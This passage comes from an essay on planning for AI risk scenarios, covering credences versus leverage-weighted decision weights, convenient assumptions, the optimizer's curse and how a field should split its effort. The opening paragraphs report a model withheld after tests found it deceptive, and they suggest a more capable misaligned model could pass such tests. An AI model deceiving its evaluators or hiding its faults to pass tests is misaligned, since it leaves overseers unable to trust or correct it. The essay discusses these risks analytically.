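Newer models haven't settled the question. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Evidently, current methods don't reliably produce an aligned model at the first attempt. But OpenAI found the problem before release, as one would expect at the lower levels of Martin's scale. At the higher levels, a misaligned model would probably have passed these tests.

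Even a model that almost always behaves well could be dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AI systems do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. He still thinks that rare failures would leave more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though he thinks rare lapses make such systems significantly more likely to appear.

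Good behaviour is hard to interpret because a planner should expect it both if alignment is easy and if it is so hard that models hide their faults. Suppose today's models would look well behaved in 95% of easy cases, 60% of middling ones and 90% of hard ones. After seeing good behaviour, the planner in the first example should raise their credence in easy alignment from 50% to 55% and in hard alignment from 30% to 31%, and lower their credence in middling alignment from 20% to 14%. The middling case would still get 67% of the decision weight.

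## Does planning for a scenario distort belief in it?

The planner in the first worked example gave scenario A, in which AI systems take over AI research soon, a credence of 20% and a decision weight of 71%. Suppose the planner spends a year on emergency plans for A, discussing it with colleagues and working out what each company would do in the first week. If no new evidence has come in, A is still 20% likely. But the planner may have gone from thinking "most of my planning should be about A" to thinking "A is probably what will happen".

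The error grows if the planner puts the new figure back into the formula. The project has ten times as much leverage in A, so weighting by leverage multiplies the odds on A by ten, from 1:4 to 2.5:1, or 71%. A planner who mistakes the 71% for a credence and weights by leverage again gets odds of 25:1, or 96%. This counts A's leverage twice and leaves B with only 4% of the weight in the plan.

A much smaller drift can change a decision. The improved undergraduate programme cuts the risk in B by 2 points and does nothing in A. At the original 20% credence in A, it is worth 1.6 points, against 1.4 for the emergency team. The emergency team is worth more once the credence in A passes about 23%. A planner whose estimate rises from 20% to 24% for no good reason will therefore choose the wrong project and lose an eighth of the available benefit.

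### Assuming that the plan can work

In April 2022 Yudkowsky attacked an extreme form of this reasoning. In it, someone's plan for surviving advanced AI depends on a doubtful assumption. They argue that if the assumption is false, everyone will die whatever anyone does, so they might as well treat it as true. This looks like leverage weighting taken to its limit. If effort achieves nothing when the assumption is false, only the futures where it is true carry weight in the decision, as in Kokotajlo's black hole example.

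Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival close to zero, so he had as much reason as anyone to find the argument tempting. He rejected it mainly because of how he expected humanity to survive, if it did. He thought people would keep working on the problem as they really saw it until their understanding turned out to be wrong in some helpful way that nobody had predicted, and that they would then be ready to take advantage. Some such miracle is unlikely, and the specific one that a particular person's plan requires is much less likely still.

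Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scheme's assumption is true and a 6% chance of some other opening nobody has thought of. If the assumption holds, the scheme adds 50 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth 0.5 points overall. General preparation that adds only 10 points, but in either case, is worth 0.7. By assuming "we're doomed otherwise", the planner left out the 6% and wrongly valued the alternatives at zero. With a better estimate, weighting by leverage would have given the right answer.

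Yudkowsky also thought that schemes of this sort usually do harm. The people who invent them tend to dismiss objections on the grounds that all is lost anyway, so they miss the flaws. If the scheme in the example antagonised people whose help would be needed later, and cut the chance of survival by 10 points in the other openings, it would lose 0.6 points there and do more harm than good overall. Even a harmless scheme takes money and people away from more realistic work.

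Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can judge such schemes well. He guessed that in a field this unfamiliar, a plan that seemed to him certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have essentially none. He had no data behind these figures, and readers less pessimistic about alignment will want to lower their estimates by less.

### One assumption after another

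Yudkowsky argued that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume that it isn't. Most don't keep count of these assumptions. He wrote that the argument from expected value could justify betting everything on an improbable assumption at most once, if at all.

The table shows how quickly the chance that all the assumptions are true falls, if they are independent.

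| Probability of each assumption | One assumption | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |

Each 30% assumption seems like a reasonable gamble, but someone who makes five of them is planning for a future with a probability of about 1 in 400. To be as worthwhile as a plan that needs only one of the assumptions, a plan that needs all five would have to do over 120 times as much good if its assumptions hold. Even if each assumption is 70% likely, at least one of the five is probably false.

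Real assumptions are rarely independent. If all five would follow from a long pause in AI development, the chance that they are all true could be as high as 30%. But it could also be zero if the plan needs both one company far ahead of its rivals and a treaty that keeps every company level. A planner should therefore estimate each assumption's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, as Taylor and MacAskill did for their hurdles to a good future.

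### Playing to your outs

Yudkowsky recommended an attitude he called "dying with dignity". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but he found the slogan depressing and preferred the card players' phrase "playing to your outs". In the game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage will almost always lose, so it is better to plan for a winning draw, however unlikely. Ladish thought both slogans described the same strategy, but that his would keep more people motivated to follow it.

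Ladish's slogan could easily encourage the habit Yudkowsky was attacking. Ladish answered by distinguishing "comfortable improbabilities" from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen in time. Someone who has no outs should look for some instead of settling for the nearest thing to one.

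A researcher who assumes that advanced AI systems will always write out their reasoning honestly is making a convenient assumption, because humanity could survive even if they don't. Finding a way to tell which AI systems to trust is closer to a necessary step, because people who hand important decisions to AI systems will need one. If survival requires five steps and each has a 30% chance, raising one of them to 40% adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance that all five succeed. The researcher can pursue that small gain without pretending that the other four steps will go well.

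This distinction requires some knowledge of how humanity might succeed, and Joe Collman doubted that anyone has enough. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he pointed out that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, whereas in life an apparent out may not be real, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the known outs may ruin others without noticing.

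Another commenter thought that outs are hard to identify even in games only slightly more complex than Magic. One out may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player fears, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any special plan. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs. He was working on things an out might require, and he worried more about people not looking for good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation.

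Card games are also a poor guide to how much to sacrifice. In a card game any win is better than any loss, so a player can ignore how much an out requires them to give up. A third commenter observed that an expensive or drastic action might be worth taking if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%, even if nothing else would improve them more. Decision weights leave out the size of the benefit, so they can't show how much is worth sacrificing either.

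### Nine failed predictions

Raymond Arnold, who designs exercises to improve researchers' judgement, saw people make convenient assumptions while he was testing a workshop on planning. He used Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose levels often have surprising solutions. Players normally experiment as they go, but Arnold told participants to write a complete plan before making a move, guess how any unfamiliar parts of the level worked, give each step a probability and try to solve the level on the first attempt.

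Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Each looked at a level for a while, concluded that it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. All three were wrong. Twice more, they came up with new assumptions, were about as confident in them, and were wrong again. One of them lowered the probability to 60% on a later attempt.

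The nine predictions weren't independent, because each researcher made three attempts at the same level. If they had been independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, all nine would have failed about 2 times in 100,000. Counting only each researcher's first attempt, the chance that all the predictions would fail is 2.7%, which still suggests overconfidence, but much less strongly. The nine failures also leave out some successes, because two of the researchers were new to the game and had solved a couple of easy levels before reaching the hard one.

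A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person found a correct plan straight away. Another failed but had given their plan a suitably low chance of working. A third gave each of three attempts about even odds, and all three failed in ways this person hadn't foreseen. Arnold had no control group and the samples were tiny, so the exercise can't show how common the error is.

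The game also differs from AI risk in that the players knew every level had a solution. As one reader pointed out, "this is impossible unless X is true" is then a good argument for X. The researchers' mistake was to think they had ruled out everything else. Nobody has guaranteed that humanity can solve alignment in time, so a person who reasons like this about AI has to assume that it can, which makes the argument weaker than it was in the game.

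Another reader thought the results could equally count against predictions of doom, since these also rely on abstract reasoning about something unfamiliar. One reply was that a plan usually needs many things to go right. If it has ten necessary parts and each has a 30% chance of failing, the plan has a 2.8% chance of success. This is a good reason to distrust complicated plans, though it doesn't apply to plans with backups or to problems that people can solve by trying again.

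### What larger experiments have found

Thinking about a possibility can make it seem more likely. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that they temporarily assume it is true and then judge how well it fits the evidence, so any task that makes them treat a hypothesis as true should have the same effect. Planning for a scenario is such a task. In one experiment described by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), people who imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election judged his victory more likely than did people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning.

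Working out the details can also make forecasts less accurate. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about professional sports games. Those who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, then did worse at predicting more general outcomes, such as which team would win. A planner who works out the first week of an AI crisis hour by hour may likewise get worse at predicting its overall outcome.

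Wanting something to happen has a less consistent effect. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) combined experiments that made an outcome desirable, usually by attaching a prize to it. In games of chance, people who had to say whether the outcome would happen were clearly biased. The average effect was equivalent to about 60% of people predicting a card when it would win them money and 40% when it would lose them money. When people gave probabilities or rated their confidence instead, the average effect was almost exactly zero. In more natural settings, the effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations.

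The wording of a question can affect how much people favor the outcome they want. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023) assigned 269 students to one of two basketball teams by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The students watched a recording of a close game, which was stopped with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of the students chose their own, compared with 48.9% when asked which team was more likely to win. Park and colleagues also mention oil experts who predicted that a well would succeed while giving it less than a 30% chance.

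The bias is stronger when the evidence for two outcomes is about equally strong. *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, found this in toy car races and a second set of tasks. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) gave 900 people evidence about who would win the 2016 US presidential election. People changed their beliefs more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they already expected.

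Fear of a bad outcome may distort belief more than hope for a good one. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify patterns on a screen, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Across five experiments with 1,714 participants, people were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. This wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns could lead to a gain. However, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports an unsuccessful search for such a bias.

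For people planning around early AI, attention and desire may have opposite effects on belief. A year of planning should make the scenario seem more likely, while fear of it should make it seem less likely. Someone who assumes that alignment is moderately hard, or that their own scheme will work, thinks about the assumption constantly and also wants it to be true, so both effects should strengthen their belief. Yudkowsky's warning applies best to these people. However, these experiments didn't ask anyone to plan by leverage, so they can't show how much doing so changes AI planners' beliefs.

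### Keeping belief and planning apart

A planner can guard against the drift by writing down a credence for every scenario before estimating leverage or working out any scenario in detail. Kelly's results are a reason to use that order, and Park and colleagues' results are a reason to ask how probable each scenario is rather than which one will happen. Later, the planner should change a recorded credence only when they can name the evidence for the change. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up is a good reason to raise the probability of early AI, but having spent a year preparing for it is not.

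Imagining the other scenarios in equal detail may not correct the distortion, although consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock usually found that open-minded experts forecast better than theory-driven ones, but *Mind Wide Open* presents his work on scenario exercises as an exception. If each scenario becomes more believable as people imagine it, the probabilities they assign may add up to too much. The planner should check the total and scale the probabilities down if it exceeds 100%.

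Each plan also needs a list of its assumptions, with a probability for each one and for all of them together. The emergency plans might work only if a company adopts them (50%), they suit the AI systems it has by then (60%) and its staff follow them under pressure (70%). If each probability is conditional on the previous assumptions being true, the chance that all three are true is 21%. A planner who estimated a 5-point cut in risk by taking all three for granted should lower that estimate to about 1 point. The list also makes it obvious when someone adds a fourth assumption to rescue the plan.

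Scoring predictions helps if they are about the plan itself. Arnold learned to give accurate probabilities in a training game within a couple of hours, but he was still miscalibrated when he began predicting things he cared about. Engelmann and colleagues found that raising the reward for accuracy by a factor of up to 200 reduced wishful thinking only when people could get clearer evidence by trying harder. A bet on whether a company will adopt the emergency plans by March can therefore be useful, because the planner can ask the company.

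Anyone who publishes a decision weight should publish the credence beside it, as Levin did by giving both the original 15% for the years before 2029 and the adjusted 44%. Otherwise two careful people can make the double-counting error together. For example, the planner might believe that A is 20% likely but tell a funder only that it has a weight of 71%. If the funder takes this for a forecast and multiplies the odds by ten again, the funder will arrive at 96%.

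## How far can estimates of leverage be trusted?

A planner who keeps credences and decision weights separate can still get the weights badly wrong, because the weights also depend on estimates of leverage. Those estimates usually rest on much less evidence than the credences do.

### What the two kinds of estimate are based on

People can score forecasts of AI progress once the date has passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions about 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the best AI score was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion.

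The record over longer periods is worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Individual forecasters also did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Those who did best on the short-run questions did not share a consistent view of the long-run risks, so a planner can't use their scores to decide whose view of those risks to trust.

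Even so, forecasters can find out they were wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues at the same organisation estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of that scenario.

Nothing comparable exists for leverage. Levin took his multipliers from survey answers to a different question, and most other estimates are one or two people's judgement. A rough calculation in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) shows where evidence is lacking. To estimate how much GovAI, a research group on AI governance, reduces existential risk, Sempere multiplied a 12% chance that advanced AI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that someone builds it in Britain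 if so, a 90% chance that the builder is then DeepMind, and a 5-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a good outcome thanks to GovAI.

The first three numbers are ordinary forecasts. The 5 points are the leverage. Sempere chose that figure mostly because Allan Dafoe, whom he associated with GovAI, had a senior post at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from under 0.5 to more than 5. When he replaced his numbers with ranges, the probability of AI's arrival ran from 1% to 30%, a factor of 30, while leverage ran from 0.1 to 10 points, a factor of 100.

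Sempere reported that using ranges instead of single numbers raised his answer about sixfold, from 0.081% to 0.52%. His inputs actually give about 0.16% with single numbers and 0.05% with ranges, so the ranges lowered the answer by about two-thirds. A forecaster would probably notice an error that large when the results came in, but no result will ever show that either of Sempere's answers is wrong.

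### Why hindsight doesn't settle it

If scenario A happens, companies adopt the emergency team's plans, and there is no disaster, that outcome is almost no evidence that the team's work helped. The team believed it was cutting the risk from 40% to 35%. The chance of avoiding disaster was therefore 65% if the team was right and 60% if its work was useless, so the good outcome is only 1.08 times as likely in the first case. To tell the two risks apart by counting disasters, a statistician working to the usual standards would need nearly 1,500 histories with the team and as many without it.

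Health charities can run trials instead, but trials don't remove the problem. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses a randomized trial in which treating children for parasitic worms raised their incomes as adults. It considers the result implausibly large and counts only 13% of it. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), GiveWell says it thinks this adjustment makes its model more accurate but doesn't know, because it can't observe the true effect. Someone estimating leverage in 2035 has to make the same kind of adjustment without a trial to start from.

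### The optimizer's curse

Errors in leverage estimates don't average out when planners use the estimates to pick the best option. An option often comes top partly because someone overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when each estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated.

Suppose a project has the same leverage, 1, in each of five scenarios. The planner doesn't know this and estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will average 1 + 1.16 × 0.5, or about 1.58. On average, the planner will overestimate the leverage of the scenario that looks best by 58%, and will have picked that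 scenario by chance. With 30 scenarios, the highest estimate would average about 2.02.

Real differences in leverage reduce the overestimate but don't remove it. If three scenarios have true leverages of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the errors are the same size as before, the planner will pick the one with the highest true leverage 73% of the time and overestimate the chosen scenario's leverage by 0.27 on average. These figures are rescaled from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A mistake in the original simulation had made this overestimate look less than half as large.

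The website Coverage Critic points out that the curse also affects people who compare causes informally, without explicit estimates of expected value.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards a common starting value, which is what the planner would have guessed before looking at the scenarios individually. If m is the starting value, then

corrected estimate = m + k × (estimate − m)

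k = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

The true variance measures how much leverage really differs between scenarios, and the error variance measures how far the estimates tend to be off. Their sum is the total variance of the estimates. When most of the variation is real, k is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move, but when most of it is error, they move nearly all the way to m. The table applies this adjustment to five scenarios with an average leverage of 1 and errors of 0.5.

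| Standard deviation of true leverage | k | Average highest estimate | Average true leverage of that scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.30 | 2.04 |

When the errors are equally large for every scenario, the correction doesn't change how the scenarios rank by leverage, but the planner should give up less to switch to the top one. In the worked example from the start, the planner thought the project had ten times as much leverage in A as in B. If k is one half and the starting assumption is that the two are equal, the planner should halve the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the ratio from 10 to about 3.2. The decision weight on A then falls from 71% to 44%, so A no longer deserves most of the planning.

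The ranking can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simulation in which speculative and well-tested projects are equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for speculative projects are four times as large. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate.

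Late scenarios are probably the more speculative ones, since nobody knows which companies or techniques will matter in 2045. Suppose true leverage has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.25 for an early scenario and 1 for a late one. Estimates of 1.6 for the early scenario and 2.5 for the late one then shrink toward the mean, to 1.48 and 1.30, so the early scenario ranks higher. Shrinkage also raises low estimates, so it doesn't always count against late scenarios. An estimate of 0.2 for the late scenario would rise to 0.84.

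One commenter on the Forum post thought the curse was a fairly minor problem because causes differ so much in their real impact, which amounts to claiming that k is close to 1. That may be true of charities in general, but nobody has measured how much leverage differs between AI scenarios, and the planner needs that figure to calculate k. Someone who has already lowered each input out of scepticism shouldn't then apply the full correction as well. For this reason, GiveWell rejected a proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate.

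Shrinking an estimate doesn't make it acceptable to try several models and keep the most flattering result. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) distinguishes two situations in product testing. A company that tests many different changes and launches the best needs no further adjustment if it uses Bayesian estimates, because these already include a starting value. It does need one if it tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. A planner who models the 2027 scenario five ways and reports the highest leverage is in the second situation.

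### A different model or a different day

Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their figures are fragile. They initially expected the future to be more valuable if AI came later, but changed their minds while making the estimates, mainly because of China. In Forethought's note, they say they could easily have put 2027 first on a different day or with a slightly different model. Taylor calls the numbers for three of the four factors "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the chance of good reflection and bargaining.

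Small changes in these estimates would reverse the order. In Taylor's column, 2027 overtakes 2035 if the chance of good-enough values in 2027 rises from 57% to 66% and the chance of good reflection and bargaining rises from 50% to 58%. In MacAskill's, raising the same two chances from 16% to 20% and from 34.5% to 44% is enough. Few people could confidently reject either pair of changes.

These numbers also cover only the value of the future. The other half of leverage is how much a person could cut the risk of takeover at each date, which depends more on what the planner does. Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate this, but they give a threshold and say it is "plausible" that experienced people meet it for 2027. They think the particular figures matter less than the main lesson, which is to take the value of the future into account.

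### Scenarios that suit one's own skills

A lawyer may think the important scenarios are the ones where governments control AI, while an engineer may favour the ones where a technical fix would work. They could be biased, but they could also be judging their comparative advantage correctly, since leverage depends on who is acting. People also choose careers because of the scenarios they believe in, so a match between someone's skills and their favourite scenario doesn't by itself show whether they are biased.

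*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* offers a little evidence against a strong bias towards one's own kind of work. Fifty readers of a blog, all with some experience of AI alignment, compared the value of options such as an extra journalist, a new think tank and better government policy with that of one more technical researcher. People with policy experience and people with technical experience gave nearly the same answers. But the respondents all read the same blog, and they were judging broad kinds of work rather than their own projects. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought the results were absurdly pessimistic about government policy.

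It helps to separate how useful a kind of work would be from how well a particular person does it. Suppose the lawyer thinks a year's work on regulation would cut the risk by 0.3 points if governments control AI and 0.1 if companies do. Engineers who know the same facts, and have nothing to gain from the answer, say 0.15 and 0.1. The lawyer claims to be twice as good as anyone else who would take the job. That may be true, and it is a reason to do the work, but it doubles both figures, so the ratio between the scenarios stays the same. A skill is a reason to favour one scenario only if it is more useful there, and people without the skill can help judge that.

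A planner's advice to others is another clue to whether their estimate of leverage can be trusted. Taylor and MacAskill give researchers and donors separate advice, for reasons that would hold whether Taylor and MacAskill were researchers or donors themselves. If the lawyer thinks engineers should also plan for the scenario where governments are in charge, the lawyer should be able to explain what engineers would do in it.

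### Getting better estimates

Averaging several people's estimates helps more when their errors are independent, so planners should write down their estimates before discussing them. In the five-scenario example, averaging six estimates with independent errors of 0.5 reduces the average overestimate of the top scenario from 0.58 to 0.24. If half the variance comes from shared mistakes, it falls only to 0.44. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, which no single expert's range would include. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

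In the same panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), forecasters considered many of the risks under specified scenarios for AI progress. Planners could copy this format in a survey on leverage, and also ask for the risk in each scenario with and without a given project. Repeating the survey some months later, without showing respondents their earlier answers, would show how much the estimates depend on the day they are given.

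Giving a range for each input shows which one deserves more research. GiveWell decided to report 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs. In its illustration, a malaria net campaign in Uganda does 18 times as much good as giving the money away as cash, with a range of 7 to 27. But people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Sempere had researchers compare nine AI safety grants from 2018 by two methods, and in many cases the same researcher's two 90% ranges for a grant didn't overlap. Comparing two methods gives a rough minimum for the error variance in the shrinkage formula, though it misses any mistake common to both.

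In Sempere's experiment, six researchers estimated what each grant had achieved that wouldn't have happened otherwise, several years after the money was spent. Many of them credited one grant with most of the total value. After an hour's discussion their ranges mostly overlapped, but Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers may have deferred to one another. He suggests having a separate group repeat the exercise. The work took about three to five hours per grant, and he estimated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate every grant made in effective altruism each year.

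Such reviews would be more useful if funders also recorded their estimates when they made the grants. Funders could then see how far the projects they had rated highest fell short, and shrink their next estimates accordingly. Reviewers would still be guessing at what would have happened without the money, but they could check who used the work and whether anyone else had been about to do it. They could do this only for the scenario that happened, so if advanced AI arrives in 2028, nobody will learn how much good the preparations for 2045 would have done.

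## What happens to the other scenarios when many planners concentrate?

One planner who works mainly on an unlikely scenario because of its leverage barely reduces preparation for a more likely one. But if everyone in a field does the same, hardly anybody will prepare for the future that will probably happen. The harm depends on how quickly extra people become less useful in the favoured scenario, and on how much of their work would still help in the more likely one.

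### Crowding

Suppose a field of 1,000 people thinks there is a 30% chance of early AI and a 70% chance of late AI. Doubling the number of people who prepare for early AI would cut the risk in that scenario by 3 percentage points, while doing the same for late AI would cut the risk there by 1 point. If equal numbers work on each, one more person has three times as much leverage in the early scenario as in the late one.

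After multiplying by the probabilities, a doubling is worth 0.9 points for early AI and 0.7 for late AI. If x is the share of people working on early AI, the field should move people until one more would do equally well on either side:

0.9 / x = 0.7 / (1 − x)

This gives x = 0.9/1.6, or about 56%, with 44% left for late AI.

| Share working on early AI | Value of one more person there, compared with late AI | Expected loss compared with the best split |
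|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 times | 0.34 points |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 0.02 points |
| 56% | equal | none |
| 80% | a third | 0.33 points |
| 90% | a seventh | 0.88 points |
| 99% | about 1/80 | 3.1 points |

If a field ignored leverage and divided its people among scenarios in proportion to their probabilities, it would lose about as much as if it put 80% of them on early AI. It would lose far more if it put nearly all of them there.

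The 56% figure assumes that doubling the effort always does three times as much for early AI, however many people join. If early AI has this advantage only because it is neglected, the advantage will shrink as more people work on it, as in the earlier example of a funder hiring researchers.

When many people respond to the same headcount, they can easily overshoot. Suppose 250 people work on early AI and 750 on late AI, and doubling the number of people does the same amount of good in either scenario, whatever the starting number. If 250 people moved to early AI, an additional person would do equal good in either scenario. If 500 moved instead, an additional person would do three times as much good working on late AI as on early AI.

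Funding may be growing faster than the number of people doing the work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field as $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. If all spending on the problem had also grown sixfold, and each doubling brought the same gain, an extra dollar in 2026 would do a sixth as much good as in 2024. The number of researchers has probably grown much more slowly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and Coefficient Giving says it is held back mainly by a shortage of its own staff time. Donors who count on early AI being neglected should therefore check more often than researchers do whether it still is.

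### What the late scenario loses

Some work that prepares for early AI becomes useless if AI comes late. A guide to halting training at one company has no value after the company fails, and a bill written for this Congress may never get another hearing. A planner who estimates leverage carefully has already accounted for this by lowering the estimate of how much such work would help if AI comes late.

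Slow work that nobody starts is easier to overlook. In the Forethought essay, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. If Dafoe had planned only for AI arriving by 2020, he would have had little reason to start the field. At 20% growth a year, a field that starts five years late is 60% smaller at every later date, unless money or alarm makes it grow faster.

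Failed warnings can also do damage. Ord worries that when people name a single year and it passes without incident, the public will dismiss them and their wider community. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many people had heard of *AI 2027* and many news outlets had reported it as a firm prediction rather than an illustrative scenario.

Suppose a public campaign warning that AI will arrive in 2027 would cut the risk by 2 points if AI comes early, but raise it by 1 point if AI comes late, because officials stop listening. If the chance of early AI is 30% and of late AI 70%, the campaign's expected benefit of 0.6 points is slightly smaller than its expected harm of 0.7. The campaigners may not notice, since much of the harm falls on people who never named a year. A campaign that gave a range of dates would do less harm. Visible progress in AI might also keep the warnings credible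 even if the worst had not happened by 2027. But if governments slowed AI down in time, the public could easily mistake the success for a false alarm.

People inside the community may lose interest too. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as when the post appeared. Someone who had given early AI only a 30% chance would have expected an uneventful 2027. That outcome would be a good reason to plan for later dates, but only weak evidence that AI is less dangerous.

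### Does early work carry over?

Greenblatt thinks these losses are usually small. In a comment on Ord's essay, he says that in most areas he expects work aimed at early AI to "transfer pretty well" to later dates and to do little harm there. He thinks work aimed at late AI tends to transfer less well to earlier dates. He still wants people who focus on early AI to think about how their work might backfire if AI comes later.

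Taylor and MacAskill write in a Forethought research note that people who work directly on scenarios where AI comes early also build a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI took longer. But they think putting off all work on the later scenarios has drawbacks, and that starting some of it now is often useful.

In Multiplier, Levin adds that research aimed at late AI suffers from crowding and relies on guesses about distant conditions. Levin considers a master's degree more flexible, because it suffers only from crowding and is quite useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029.

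*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research could still help if AI arrives early, because people could start it now and AI agents could finish it in a couple of years. Researchers with this aim should choose somewhat different projects, perhaps ones that set out the open problems clearly enough for another researcher to take over. A half-finished theory is better than none, but the people who write it could have spent the time on safeguards for the AI systems that companies already use.

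Carry-over greatly affects the best split. In the 1,000-person example, suppose each person who prepares for early AI also does a fraction c of a person's work on late AI, while work on late AI doesn't help with early AI. The best share for early AI is then 56% divided by (1 − c). If c is a quarter, the share rises to 75%. If c is 44% or more, everyone should work on early AI, even though late AI is more than twice as likely.

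Greenblatt's claim that late work transfers less well is just as important. If a quarter of the work carried over in both directions, the best share for early AI would be only 60%. He gives no examples or measurements for either direction, so a planner has to judge each kind of work separately.

An average figure for carry-over can also hide gaps. Safety research for 2028 might supply 60% of the research needed in 2040 but do nothing to build trust between American and Chinese officials. If almost nobody is building that trust, the first few people to try could add a great deal. A field that mostly works on early AI should therefore look for the later tasks that its work doesn't help with, especially those nobody can rush when the time comes.

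### Is the field hedging or betting?

Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. A field that hedges gives early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early arrival.

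He isn't sure, because it is "hard to know the full portfolio of work". His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work on very early AI than for work on late AI. This is weak evidence about what people do, since they often campaign for whatever they think is missing. He is more confident that the field underrates projects that need five years or more. As his book example showed, such projects lose only a fifth of their value on his forecast, and he wants the field to include a number of them.

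Levin, by contrast, isn't sure that the field's effort is "especially far off" from the leverage-weighted figures, which put 44% on the years before 2029. But these figures are a doubtful target for a whole field, because part of Levin's threefold multiplier reflects neglect, and that part shrinks as more people plan for those years. If returns are logarithmic and work on one scenario doesn't help in others, the best share of effort for those years is between the unadjusted 15% and the leverage-weighted 44%.

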